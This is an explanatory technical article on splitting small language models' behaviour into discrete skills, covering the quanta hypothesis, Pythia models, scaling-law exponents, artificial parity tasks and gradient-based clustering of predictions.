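# Splitting small language models' behaviour into discrete components, and how those components appear with model size

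## What it means to split a model's behaviour into parts

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Here, its behaviour means the whole set of those predictions. To split that behaviour into parts, some researchers collect thousands of predictions from a small model, group those that seem to draw on the same learned skill, and study when each skill appears during training and at what model size. Nobody has settled whether the skills are separate things inside the model or whether the grouping imposes boundaries on something gradual.

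Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used an algorithm to sort 10,000 predictions from one of the smallest public models into 400 groups. In one group, the model continues a sequence of numbers, such as predicting 6 after list items 4 and 5. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, point out another group, in which the model predicts line breaks in text whose lines have a fixed width, such as source code, email archives and court rulings.

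### Two skills or one

Differing outputs, a number in one case and a newline in the other, are not enough to make these two skills. The number group itself contains many different numbers, and a newline can also end a paragraph or a line of code. Michaud and colleagues inspected their groups by hand and found that most collected predictions of a single token, though usually one that followed for one coherent reason. In some groups, the tokens varied but followed a more abstract rule.

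The two cases differ more clearly in what the model has to work out from the text. Continuing a list takes the last number and the rule "add one". Predicting a line break takes more information. When Gurnee and colleagues wrapped the Gettysburg Address at 40 characters, the first line stopped after "Four score and seven years ago our", which is 34 characters long. The next word, "fathers", needs eight more with its space, and only six remain. So the prediction depends on the number of characters in the line so far, the line width, and the length of the word that would otherwise come next. None of these is given directly in the input, which is a string of integers, each standing for a word or a piece of one. The model has to infer the line width from earlier lines.

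A stricter test is to damage part of the model and see which predictions get worse. Gurnee and colleagues did this while studying line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's commercial model. When they erased the model's internal record of the character count, its errors rose substantially only where the next token was a newline. In that model, at least, character counting can fail while most other prediction still works. The evidence for small models is thinner. It consists of the group that Michaud and colleagues found and a remark by Gurnee and colleagues that even tiny models can break lines given enough context.

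In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads (units that carry information from earlier tokens to the current position) that turn a token into its successor. The same head turns 1 into 2, Monday into Tuesday and January into February, so the model may have one skill where a reader would list three. One head can also serve different skills. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the strongest successor head also helps to complete acronyms. Over 128 random passages, predictions that called for a successor accounted for only 38% of the error that this head removed. A shared head is therefore weak evidence that two behaviours are one skill.

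Michaud and colleagues call an indivisible unit of skill or knowledge a quantum (plural quanta). They hypothesise that a model has either learned a given quantum or not, and that everything it learns comes in such units, an assumption they rate as probably their riskiest. The more cautious term "component of behaviour" means a group of predictions that seem to depend on the same skill or piece of knowledge. Sorting a model's predictions into groups yields components, but showing that any of them is a quantum takes further argument.

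### Prediction, loss and training

The pieces of text that a language model works on are tokens: common words, fragments of rarer words, digits, punctuation marks, newlines. The models in most of these studies share a vocabulary of 50,304 of them. A prediction, or sample, is one token in its context, which the model must predict from the text before it. Researchers score it by its loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next:

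$$\ell = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the context and $y$ is the token that followed. The loss is in nats with the natural logarithm and in bits with the base-2 logarithm. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Probability given to the token that came next | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 6.64 |
| 1 in 50,304 (a blind guess) | 10.83 | 15.62 |

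The 10,000 predictions that Michaud and colleagues sorted all had a loss below 0.1 nats, so the model gave the right token a probability above 90%. They reasoned that a model may have no mechanism for a prediction it gets wrong, which would leave nothing to group. Their 400 groups therefore describe what the model does well, and half-learned skills would hardly appear in them.

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. In each training step, a program computes the gradient over a batch of text and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After training, researchers can use the gradient on a single prediction to see which parameters matter for it, and Michaud and colleagues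 grouped predictions whose gradients point in similar directions. A checkpoint is a copy of all the parameters saved partway through training, and with a series of them a researcher can see when the model began to get a given prediction right.

### The Pythia models and The Pile

Most of this research uses one family of models, *Pythia*. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order, and released them with the data. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps. The release includes 154 checkpoints of each model: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from there to the end. Researchers can therefore follow the loss on a single token in a single document over the training run or across model sizes.

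The Pythia models were trained on The Pile, a curated collection of English-language datasets that includes web pages, computer code, scientific and medical papers, and legal documents. This mixture affects what the models learn. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, sorted 780,000 predictions of the smallest Pythia model and found 510 groups. The groups include the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions, the comma between addresses in an email header, and the bracket after the name of a function. A model trained on novels would presumably produce different groups.

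The names of the models invite a mistake about size. They give the total number of parameters, and in a small model most of those sit in two large tables. One table turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) on the way in, and the other turns the final vector into a score for every token on the way out. What remains are the non-embedding parameters, and Biderman and colleagues recommend these as the measure of size for most analyses. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) gives both counts:

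| Model | All parameters | Non-embedding parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 14,067,712 | 1,189,888 |
| Pythia-31M | 30,494,720 | 4,739,072 |
| Pythia-70M | 70,426,624 | 18,915,328 |
| Pythia-160M | 162,322,944 | 85,056,000 |
| Pythia-410M | 405,334,016 | 302,311,424 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,414,647,808 | 1,208,602,624 |

Pythia-70M's vectors have 512 entries, so its two tables of 50,304 × 512 numbers contain 51,511,296 in total, exactly the difference between the two columns. The model that Michaud and colleagues describe as having 19 million parameters is the same one that Gurnee and colleagues describe as having 70 million. It was the smallest in the suite in 2023. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, has since added two smaller ones. Pythia-14M has about a sixteenth of Pythia-70M's non-embedding parameters, although its name suggests a fifth.

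### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

A scaling curve plots loss against model size, amount of data or training steps. For the mean loss over a large body of text the curve is usually close to a power law, in which the loss is proportional to a fixed power of the size:

$$L \propto N^{-\alpha}$$

When both axes are logarithmic, this is a straight line, so the mean loss does not change abruptly at any size. Michaud and colleagues measured the mean loss of the Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of The Pile and found $\alpha \approx 0.083$ over the first six sizes, leaving out a seventh model that did not fit the trend. With that exponent, making a model ten times larger lowers its mean loss by about 17%.

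In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short sums until they reached 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues add that the threshold for an ability is not fixed, since better training data might lower it. They also warn that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress, and researchers still dispute how many of these jumps result from the choice of metric.

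Much of the interest in components of behaviour comes from the hope of explaining why a model's average loss falls smoothly with size while some individual abilities appear suddenly. If a model acquires many small skills one at a time, each suddenly, the loss averaged over all of them could still fall smoothly.

### Copying from earlier in the text

Induction is so common in language models that every method for sorting their behaviour has to account for it. In induction, the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, if a document mentions Zelda Quint on its first page, the model can predict "Quint" when "Zelda" comes up again, even if the name never appeared in its training data. The attention heads that do this are called induction heads.

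Induction heads form early in training. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) observe in *PolyPythias* that the Pythia models' answers to test questions stop being random at around step 1,000, after some two billion tokens, roughly when earlier work had seen induction heads appear. They also cite a study that found these heads in Pythia models of every size it examined, all within the first few thousand steps.

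Predictions made by induction are awkward to group by skill, because the mechanism is one of the best understood in the field but the predicted token can be anything. Michaud and colleagues excluded these predictions by dropping every token that completed a three-token sequence already present in the context. They did this because copying is so frequent that it might crowd out other skills, and because their method had trouble putting these predictions into one group in early trials. The second reason counts against the method, since a procedure that groups by mechanism should have brought these predictions together if one mechanism produces them all.

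### Behaviour, activations and weights

Sorting a model's predictions is one of several ways to split the model into parts. It starts from the model's behaviour and works towards its internals. It produces a list of examples, such as fifty places where the model continued a numbered list. Michaud and colleagues say explicitly that such a list does not explain how the model does this.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network, to rebuild those activations as a sum of a few patterns drawn from a large stock. Each pattern is called a feature, and researchers hope it stands for something a person can name. Gould and colleagues applied the technique to tokens that belong to ordered series and found a feature that is present in "2", "32", "February" and "second".

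Parameter decomposition looks for simpler pieces that add up to the model's trained weights, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them for any one prediction. Such a piece might be the mechanism behind a skill, whereas a group of predictions shows only the skill's effects.

If skills are real, these methods should produce similar lists. Gordon and colleagues matched half of their 510 groups to features from sparse autoencoders. They count this as confirmation, but it is partial at best. The groups came from Pythia-14M and the features from Pythia-70M, so a missing match could reflect the difference between the models as easily as a fault in either method.

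Agreement on a list would not prove that the items on it are discrete, either. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that together represent the number of characters in a line. Each responds to its own range of counts, which overlaps with those of its neighbours. The same representation can also be described as a single smooth curve through six dimensions, running from a count of 1 to 150. Both descriptions are accurate, but Gurnee and colleagues consider the curve simpler. A method that looks for separate pieces found ten in a quantity that varies continuously.

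### Why researchers use small models

The first reason is the amount of computation required. A gradient has one entry per parameter, so the gradients for 10,000 predictions from Pythia-70M contain some 190 billion numbers, even without the two token tables. Michaud and colleagues needed a few hours on one high-end graphics processor to compare all the gradients with each other, and they restricted the method to this model because of the computation involved. The largest Pythia model would require 600 times as many numbers for the same predictions.

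The other reason is that the checkpoints and training text are public. Companies seldom release these for their large commercial models, and without them outsiders can't tell when a skill appeared or how often the text required it. Only experiments can show whether findings from a model of this size carry over to large ones. Successor heads are an encouraging case, since Gould and colleagues found them in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

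Small models also take little enough computing power to train more than once. The original suite has a single standard run per size, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden drop in loss between two sizes might be noise from one run. Van der Wal and colleagues have since trained nine more runs at each of five sizes, varying the starting weights and the order of the data. They stopped at 410 million parameters because they lacked the computing power to go further, so a sudden drop between larger sizes could still be noise.

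## How discrete skills could produce a smooth scaling curve

Skills learned in separate jumps can add up to a smooth power law if some are needed far more often than others to predict text. Michaud and colleagues worked out how much more often, and linked the slope of the scaling curve to how common the skills are in the training text.

### The quanta hypothesis

The theory consists of three conjectures:

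1. Predicting text breaks down into a countable set of all-or-nothing quanta, and a model's performance depends on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, which puts them in a natural order. A well-trained model learns them in that order, so its performance depends only on how many it has learned.
3. The use frequencies of the quanta follow a power law. (A quantum's use frequency is the share of predictions in the training text that it improves.)

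Under the second conjecture, a larger model has the same skills as a smaller one plus some rarer ones. The third one resembles Zipf's law, the observation that a few words make up much of any text while most words are rare. As a formula, the quantum with rank $k$ has the use frequency

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

Here $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all ranks, and dividing by it makes the frequencies add up to 1. The positive number $\alpha$ sets how steeply the frequencies fall with rank. Nearly all predictions depend on a few quanta when $\alpha$ is large, but many depend on rare quanta when it is close to zero.

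### From use frequencies to loss

To turn these frequencies into a loss, Michaud and colleagues assume that every prediction is monogenic, meaning that it depends on one quantum at most. Suppose that the mean loss on the predictions that use a quantum is $b$ before the model learns it and $a$ afterwards, with the same $a$ and $b$ for every quantum. A model that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has the mean loss

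$$L_n = \sum_{k \le n} a\,p_k + \sum_{k>n} b\,p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k$$

The last sum is the share of predictions whose quantum the model still lacks. An integral approximates it well, and the result is

$$L_n - a \approx \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The left side is the excess loss, the part of the loss that further quanta could still remove. It follows a power law in the number of quanta, with exponent $\alpha$.

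If $\alpha = 1$, $\zeta(2)$ is about 1.645, so the most common quantum helps with 61% of predictions, the second with 15% and the third with 7%. Once a model has learned 10 quanta, 5.8% of predictions still need a quantum it lacks, and after 100 quanta 0.6% do. Every new quantum still causes a jump, but the 11th helps with only 0.5% of predictions and the 101st with 0.006%, so the jumps soon become too small to see in the average.

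Language models have much smaller exponents. The 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured across the sizes of Pythia gives a very different picture if one puts it into the same formula:

| Quanta learned | Predictions unserved, α = 1 | Predictions unserved, α = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 92% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00006% | 30% |

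At this exponent, a model would need about 600 billion quanta to bring the unserved share down to 10%. That is roughly twice the number of tokens in Pythia's training run, so the figure is hard to take literally. It may be so high partly because 0.083 describes the total loss, while the formula describes the loss above the floor $a$. Text is never fully predictable, so the floor is above zero, and subtracting it would give a larger exponent and fewer quanta.

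The assumption that $a$ and $b$ are the same for every quantum is also a simplification. A model that lacks the skill for a rare token would presumably start with a higher loss on it than on a common one. Michaud and colleagues tried a version in which a model without the quantum predicts the token according to its overall frequency. If learning the quantum brings the loss to zero, the excess loss gains a term proportional to $n^{-\alpha}\log n$, and the curve is only approximately a power law. If learning instead multiplies the probability of the right token by a fixed factor, the excess loss is a pure power law. So the result depends on the power law in use frequencies but not on equal gains.

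### Parameters, data and training steps

Researchers can't count a model's quanta directly, but they can vary its size, the amount of data and the length of training. They need to relate each of these to $n$ separately.

Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $C$. A model with $N$ parameters then has room for about $N/C$ quanta, and its excess loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

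For data, they assume that a model learns a quantum once it has seen at least $\tau$ examples that use it. A training set of $D$ examples contains about $D\,p_k$ uses of the quantum with rank $k$, so the last one learned is the one for which $D\,p_n = \tau$. Since $p_n$ is proportional to $n^{-(\alpha+1)}$,

$$n \propto \left(\frac{D}{\tau}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad L - a \propto D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

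The exponent for data is therefore $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, which is always smaller than the exponent for parameters. With $\alpha = 1$, a model with ten times the parameters learns ten times as many quanta, and its excess loss falls to a tenth. With ten times the data, it learns only 3.2 times as many quanta, and its excess loss falls to 32%, because each new quantum is rarer than the last and takes more text to learn.

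The scaling exponent for training steps is the same as for data if the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it is used. This applies to models that see each text only once, so that more data also means longer training.

If these links held, it might be possible to forecast abilities. Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often a skill would improve predictions in the training text, which would give its place in the order in which models learn skills. The same reasoning could explain why performance improves suddenly with scale on some tasks and gradually on others. It improves suddenly if a task needs one skill, or several that are close together in the order, and gradually if the skills it needs are far apart.

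### Comparing the predicted exponents with measurements

The two exponents depend on the same $\alpha$, so measuring one lets us predict the other. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found an exponent of 0.076 for parameters. The theory then predicts $0.076/1.076 \approx 0.071$ for data, but they measured 0.095. No value of $\alpha$ fits both measurements, because the theory requires the data exponent to be the smaller of the two, and here it is the larger.

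Pythia's training curves deviate in the opposite direction. The theory uses the parameter exponent of 0.083 to predict an exponent of about 0.077 for training steps. Michaud and colleagues measured lower exponents, between 0.037 and 0.06, during the training of the first four Pythia models.

Michaud and colleagues also looked at exponents collected from many earlier deep learning studies, not all of them about language. In most of the results from Rosenfeld and colleagues, the data exponent is below the parameter exponent, as the theory requires. The exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for language models in 2022 are slightly closer to $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ than to the equality that other theories propose. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the measurements are too messy to support or contradict their model. That seems fair, since the collection mixes dataset size with training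 steps, and an unknown floor in the loss can distort the two exponents by different amounts. Still, the relation fails most clearly in one of the best-known studies of language models, so it can't count as confirmed.

### An artificial task made of separate skills

Nobody knows the quanta of real text, so Michaud and colleagues built a task, called multitask sparse parity, whose quanta they knew in advance. The parity of a group of bits is 0 if the group contains an even number of ones and 1 if the number is odd. Their main experiment had 500 subtasks, and each input had 600 bits. In the first 500 bits, a single 1 marked which subtask applied. The other 100 bits were random, and each subtask used its own fixed set of three of them. The network had to output the parity of those three bits without being told which they were.

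The subtasks represent quanta, and their frequencies followed the power law with $\alpha = 0.4$, so the most common subtask came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 units for up to 200,000 steps, using 20,000 inputs per step. In separate runs, they limited the training set to between 10,000 and 5 million examples and trained on it repeatedly.

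The loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped steeply. The drops came roughly in order of how frequent the subtasks were, and the loss averaged over all subtasks fell smoothly as an approximate power law. The same pattern appeared as model size or the amount of data increased, with the network failing at a given subtask below a certain scale and succeeding above it. The results were noisier for model size than for data, possibly because the random starting weights influence which subtasks a small network learns.

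The experiment shows that discrete skills can produce a smooth scaling curve. It offers no evidence that they do so in language, because the task makes sudden learning likely. A network that has found two of the three relevant bits still has to guess the answer, so partial knowledge does not improve its predictions. Even on this task, the learning may be less sudden than the drop in loss. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) argued in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that when a network learns a single parity, its weights move steadily towards the solution while the loss stays level.

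The exponents did not match the theory exactly, although the data had precisely the structure that it assumes:

- For training steps, the theory predicts $0.4/1.4 \approx 0.29$, and the measured exponent was about 0.45. Rare subtasks took less time than expected. The time to learn a subtask grew as $p_k^{-0.81}$ instead of $p_k^{-1}$.
- For parameters, the exponent was below $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ was small and above it when $\alpha$ was large. Michaud and colleagues suspect that a larger network is also easier to train, apart from having more room.
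- For data, the exponent was well above the prediction when $\alpha$ was small. Michaud and colleagues recorded each network at the point where its loss on new examples was lowest, and some networks learned further subtasks after that point. When they included these, the number of subtasks learned grew with data about as predicted.

The faster learning of rare subtasks explains only part of the gap for training steps. If the steps needed to learn a subtask grow as $p_k^{-0.81}$, the predicted exponent would rise from 0.29 to about 0.35. Some of the remaining gap may arise because the formula assumes infinitely many subtasks, while the network has only 500 to learn and its loss reaches zero once it has learned them all. The mismatch also weakens the comparison with language models, because if the exponents are this far off when the theory's main assumption holds by construction, a discrepancy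 of 0.02 in real models is little evidence of whether quanta exist.

Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) is a predecessor of this theory. In its model, a learner has to acquire a discrete set of features and learns each one the first time it appears in the data. If the frequencies of the features follow Zipf's law, the average error falls as a power law. But because one occurrence is enough, the error depends on which rare features a training set happens to contain, so it varies widely from one set to the next. Michaud and colleagues require many examples of each quantum, which makes the curve steadier.

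Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) later analysed multitask sparse parity by replacing the network with a simplified model whose learning equations they could solve exactly. They derived from this model both the sudden learning of single skills and the power laws for the total loss.

### Skills that depend on other skills

In multitask sparse parity, every skill is independent of the others. That seems unlikely in language, since a model can hardly learn to balance nested brackets before it can recognise a bracket. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that it might be better to think of the quanta as a hierarchy, in which some depend on others.

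Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, propose a rule for the order of learning in such a hierarchy. Training averages gradients over many examples, but only those that require a missing quantum $q$ push the parameters consistently towards it. The push is therefore proportional to $p_q$, the share of examples that require $q$. They call this share the demand for the quantum, and it corresponds to the use frequency.

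The time to learn the quantum also depends on how far the parameters have to move, $d_q$, and on how much progress the gradients of those examples make in that direction, $s_q$. Both depend on $I$, the set of quanta that the model already has. With the learning rate $\eta$,

$$T_q(I) \approx \frac{d_q(I)}{\eta\,p_q\,s_q(I)} \propto \frac{\kappa_q(I)}{p_q}, \qquad \kappa_q(I) = \frac{d_q(I)}{s_q(I)}$$

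The conditional complexity $\kappa_q(I)$ is how hard quantum $q$ is to learn given what the model can already do. Among the quanta within reach, the model next learns the one with the highest ratio of demand to conditional complexity, $p_q/\kappa_q(I)$. Minniti and colleagues give the example of a network that has to compute $x^8$. Learning this directly may be very hard, but a network that has learned to square a number can do so three times in a row. If all quanta were equally complex, the model would learn them in order of frequency, as in the original theory.

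Hierarchical sparse parity extends the parity task to test the rule. Its subtasks form trees, and each subtask has its own pair of bits. The answer to a subtask at the root of a tree is the parity of its pair. The answer to any other subtask is the NAND of its pair's parity and the answer to the subtask above it. NAND gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. The network receives the bits, an arbitrary label for the subtask and the correct answer, but no information about the tree.

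Minniti and colleagues first ran a version with 64 subtasks and no hierarchy. The model tended to learn frequent subtasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. In four repeat runs with new starting weights or a new assignment of frequencies, the correlation was between −0.63 and −0.77. Frequency therefore explains much of the order, but not all of it. The average loss fell over a span 22.6 times as wide as the span for a typical subtask.

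Minniti and colleagues then gave a network 32 subtasks that each combined two parts, one private to the subtask and one shared with others. In the subtask they single out, the loss fell in two steps. The level between the steps is what we would expect if the network had learned only one of the two inputs to a NAND. If that input is 0, the answer must be 1. If it is 1, the answer depends on the other input, and the network can do no better than chance. Each case occurs half the time, so the expected loss is half a bit. The loss stayed near this value for more than 10,000 training steps, until the network learned the shared part. A prediction that depends on two quanta can therefore improve in two jumps, and one that depends on many might appear to improve gradually. However, this was a single run, and they caution that the loss alone doesn't prove that the network computes the two parts separately.

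Their clearest evidence that learning order depends on the data came from varying how often the lower subtasks appeared. Each lower subtask builds on the answer to the one above it, its parent, so a network might be expected to learn the parent first. When lower subtasks were 1.1 times as frequent as their parents, it did so in all 96 cases across three runs. At twice the frequency, it learned the lower subtask first in 7 cases, and at five times the frequency, in 73. In those cases, it had evidently found a way to get the answer without first working out the parent's.

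It is less clear how much conditional complexity improves predictions of learning time beyond frequency alone. In a hierarchy of 60 subtasks, frequency alone accounted for 91.4% of the variance in log learning time. Including depth in the hierarchy raised this to 93.2%, and each further level made a subtask take about 1.14 times as long to learn. Depth is only a rough substitute for conditional complexity, which nobody has measured independently of the learning times in this task. Without that measurement, the rule is hard to refute, because one can attribute any unexpected learning order to differences in complexity.

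### Where the power law in use frequencies might come from

The original theory simply assumes that use frequencies follow a power law. Minniti and colleagues derive it from the shape of the hierarchy. Suppose that each level contains $\rho$ times as many skills as the level above, and that each skill is used $\beta$ times less often. The frequencies then follow a power law in rank, with

$$1 + \alpha = \frac{\log \beta}{\log \rho}$$

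If the number of skills doubles at each level down and the frequency with which each is used falls by a factor of 2.3, $\alpha$ is 0.2. In language, a few general skills, such as recognising a noun phrase, would be near the top, and the number of specialised skills would grow rapidly further down.

Minniti and colleagues set $\alpha$ to three different values in their artificial task and measured how the loss fell with the number of parameters and the number of training examples:

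| α set in the task | Parameter exponent, measured | Data exponent, predicted | Data exponent, measured | Earlier half of the range | Later half of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.203 | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.188 | 0.107 |
| 0.25 | 0.259 | 0.200 | 0.253 | 0.284 | 0.153 |
| 0.339 | 0.320 | 0.253 | 0.288 | 0.434 | 0.116 |

The measured exponents for parameters are within 6% of the predicted value, $\alpha$. They come from networks of ten widths with a single set of random seeds. For the largest $\alpha$, some networks became unstable late in training, so Minniti and colleagues used earlier checkpoints for those.

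The data exponents are less convincing. A power law has the same exponent everywhere, but here the exponent was much smaller in the later half of the range than in the earlier half, by a factor of almost four for the largest $\alpha$. Minniti and colleagues point out that the agreement over the whole range therefore depends on where the range begins and ends.

Their formulas also allow rarer skills to need more parameters. If the parameters needed for the quantum of rank $k$ grow as $k^{\delta}$, the parameter exponent becomes $\alpha/(1+\delta)$ while the data exponent stays at $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. This could reconcile the theory with the measurements of Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues. With $\alpha \approx 0.105$ and $\delta \approx 0.38$, the formulas reproduce both measured exponents, and the thousandth quantum would need about 14 times as many parameters as the first. But two adjustable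 numbers can fit any two exponents of this kind, so the match would support the theory only if researchers could separately measure how many parameters a skill needs.

Minniti and colleagues have also applied their framework to a small model that spells out numbers in words, but not yet to natural language.

### Scaling as the gradual approximation of a smooth function

A power law can arise without any discrete skills. In *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, Sharma and Kaplan (2022) treat learning as the approximation of a smooth function. Imagine that each text is a point on a smooth surface with $d$ dimensions, and that the right prediction changes gradually from one point to the next. A model with $N$ parameters in effect divides this surface into about $N$ patches and uses a simple approximation within each. The width of a patch is proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. If the approximation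 is linear, its error is proportional to the square of the width, and the excess loss to the square of the error:

$$L - a \propto N^{-4/d}$$

An exponent of 0.076 would correspond to a surface with about 53 dimensions. On this account, language models improve slowly with size because texts can differ along so many directions.

The two theories imply the same average loss but different changes in single predictions. If scaling refines a smooth approximation, a larger model should do slightly better on almost everything. If it adds quanta, a larger model should do much better on a few predictions and no better on most others, at least where predictions are monogenic. Researchers can't tell which theory is right from the slope of the average curve, so they turned to the loss on single tokens.

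In the Pythia models, the loss on most tokens falls at several model sizes rather than at one. Michaud and colleagues can explain this by treating those predictions as polygenic, meaning that each depends on several quanta. They concede that it could be simpler to view scaling as a smooth process than to assume that most tasks depend on many discrete quanta. Because enough small jumps can approximate any gradual curve, gradual improvement on a token can't refute the hypothesis, and evidence for discreteness has to come from something other than the shape of the curve.

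They raise two further doubts. A larger network may learn different things from a smaller one, instead of the same things plus some rarer ones. Larger networks also learn more from the same amount of text, whereas in the theory size and data limit the number of quanta independently.

In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill tries to derive both accounts from one description of the data. He uses percolation theory, which describes how points merge into clusters as random links form between them. With few links, there are many separate clusters. Once the links are dense enough, one cluster contains a large share of the points, and near that threshold cluster sizes follow a power law. In Brill's model, a natural dataset can take one of two forms. It may consist mainly of one connected surface with few dimensions, in which case scaling is the gradual approximation that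 Sharma and Kaplan describe. Or it may consist of discrete clusters whose sizes follow a power law, which act as quanta. Whether learning is discrete would then depend on the data rather than on the network. Brill suggests ways to derive numerical predictions for language models from this, which would be needed to tell which form text takes.

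## Grouping predictions by the gradients they produce

If quanta exist, predictions that depend on the same quantum should rely on the same weights. Michaud and colleagues used this idea to develop Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), which groups predictions whose gradients point in similar directions. QDG produced the 400 groups described earlier, which are their main evidence for quanta in a real language model. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the grouping reflects the model rather than the procedure.

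### The procedure

QDG has six steps:

1. Run Pythia-70M on held-out text from The Pile and keep predictions with a loss below 0.1 nats.
2. Discard those that the model could have made by copying from the context, and take 10,000 of the rest.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on each prediction and write it as one long vector.
4. Divide each vector by its length.
5. Measure the angle between every two vectors and convert it to a similarity between 0 and 1.
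6. Use spectral clustering to divide the predictions into 400 groups.

Michaud and colleagues limit the loss to exclude predictions for which the model has no mechanism, and also because they suspect that very confident predictions are more likely to be monogenic, which the grouping requires. They describe their check for copying as not very comprehensive. It detects only exact repeats of three tokens. If a document contains "with Zelda Quint" and later "to Zelda Quint", the second "Quint" passes the check even though the model could have copied it, because the word before "Zelda" has changed.

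The gradients cover the attention layers and the layers that process each position separately. They omit the two token tables, which are very large and may reflect the input and output tokens more than the computation in between. They also omit the layers that rescale the vectors, because these seemed less informative in experiments with toy tasks.

### The similarity formula

The fifth step starts with the cosine of the angle between two gradients, $C_{ij}$, which is their dot product once each has length 1. The conference version of the paper by Michaud and colleagues converts it into an angular similarity:

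$$\hat C_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\arccos(C_{ij})}{\pi}$$

A model with three parameters might make three predictions with gradients (3, 4, 0), (4, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first two have length 5, so scaling them to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0). Their cosine is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, so the angle between them is about 16 degrees and the formula gives a similarity of 0.91. Each has a cosine of 0 with the third gradient, so the angle is 90 degrees and the formula gives 0.5.

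| Cosine | Angle | Angular similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 |
| 0.96 | 16° | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.67 |
| 0 | 90° | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 120° | 0.33 |
| −1 | 180° | 0 |

Unrelated gradients therefore have a similarity of 0.5, and only opposite ones have a similarity of 0. The background of 0.5 does little harm, since adding the same amount to every pair doesn't change the differences between pairs. The treatment of opposite gradients is more questionable, because two predictions that pull the same weights in opposite directions may well share a mechanism, but the formula gives them a lower similarity than two unrelated predictions.

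Spectral clustering treats the predictions as a network in which more similar predictions have stronger links. It uses the eigenvectors of a matrix describing these links to give each prediction coordinates, so that strongly linked predictions lie close together. A simpler algorithm, k-means, then finds 400 centres and assigns each prediction to the nearest one. The algorithm always returns the number of groups that the researcher requests. In the example, asking for two groups puts the first two predictions together and leaves the third by itself, and asking for three gives each prediction its own group.

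### When similar gradients point to a shared skill

QDG assumes that a prediction's gradient should be large for the weights that helped to produce it and close to zero for the rest. The gradients of two predictions should therefore overlap if they use the same part of the model and be close to orthogonal if they use different parts. Michaud and colleagues call this a crude proxy.

A little algebra shows where the proxy can fail. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by a matrix of weights, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. At a single position in the text, the gradient for the weights is the matrix $\delta x^\top$. The cosine between two such gradients is a product:

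$$\cos(\delta_1 x_1^\top,\ \delta_2 x_2^\top) = \cos(\delta_1, \delta_2)\,\cos(x_1, x_2)$$

Two predictions have similar gradients in this layer only if the layer's inputs are similar and the loss would change in a similar way with its output. Predictions that use the same skill can fail the second condition if the skill produces many different tokens. For example, an attention head that copies "Quint" in one document and "Monday" in another does the same job in both, but different changes in its output would reduce the loss. This may be why QDG had trouble grouping predictions made by induction.

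Grouping by gradients can also make the opposite error, putting together predictions that the model made for different reasons. The derivative of the loss with respect to the model's score for a token is $p-1$ for the token that came next and $p$ for every other token, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. Two predictions of a comma therefore send similar signals back through the network, especially if the same wrong tokens share the remaining probability. Leaving out the gradients of the output table doesn't prevent this error, because the signal passes through that table on its way to all the other layers.

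Michaud and colleagues tested QDG on multitask sparse parity, where they knew the subtask behind each prediction. They trained a network with 500 hidden units and took 10,000 inputs that it answered almost perfectly. Gradients from the same subtask were on average more similar than gradients from different subtasks. Gradients can therefore reveal shared mechanisms, at least when each input depends on one skill.

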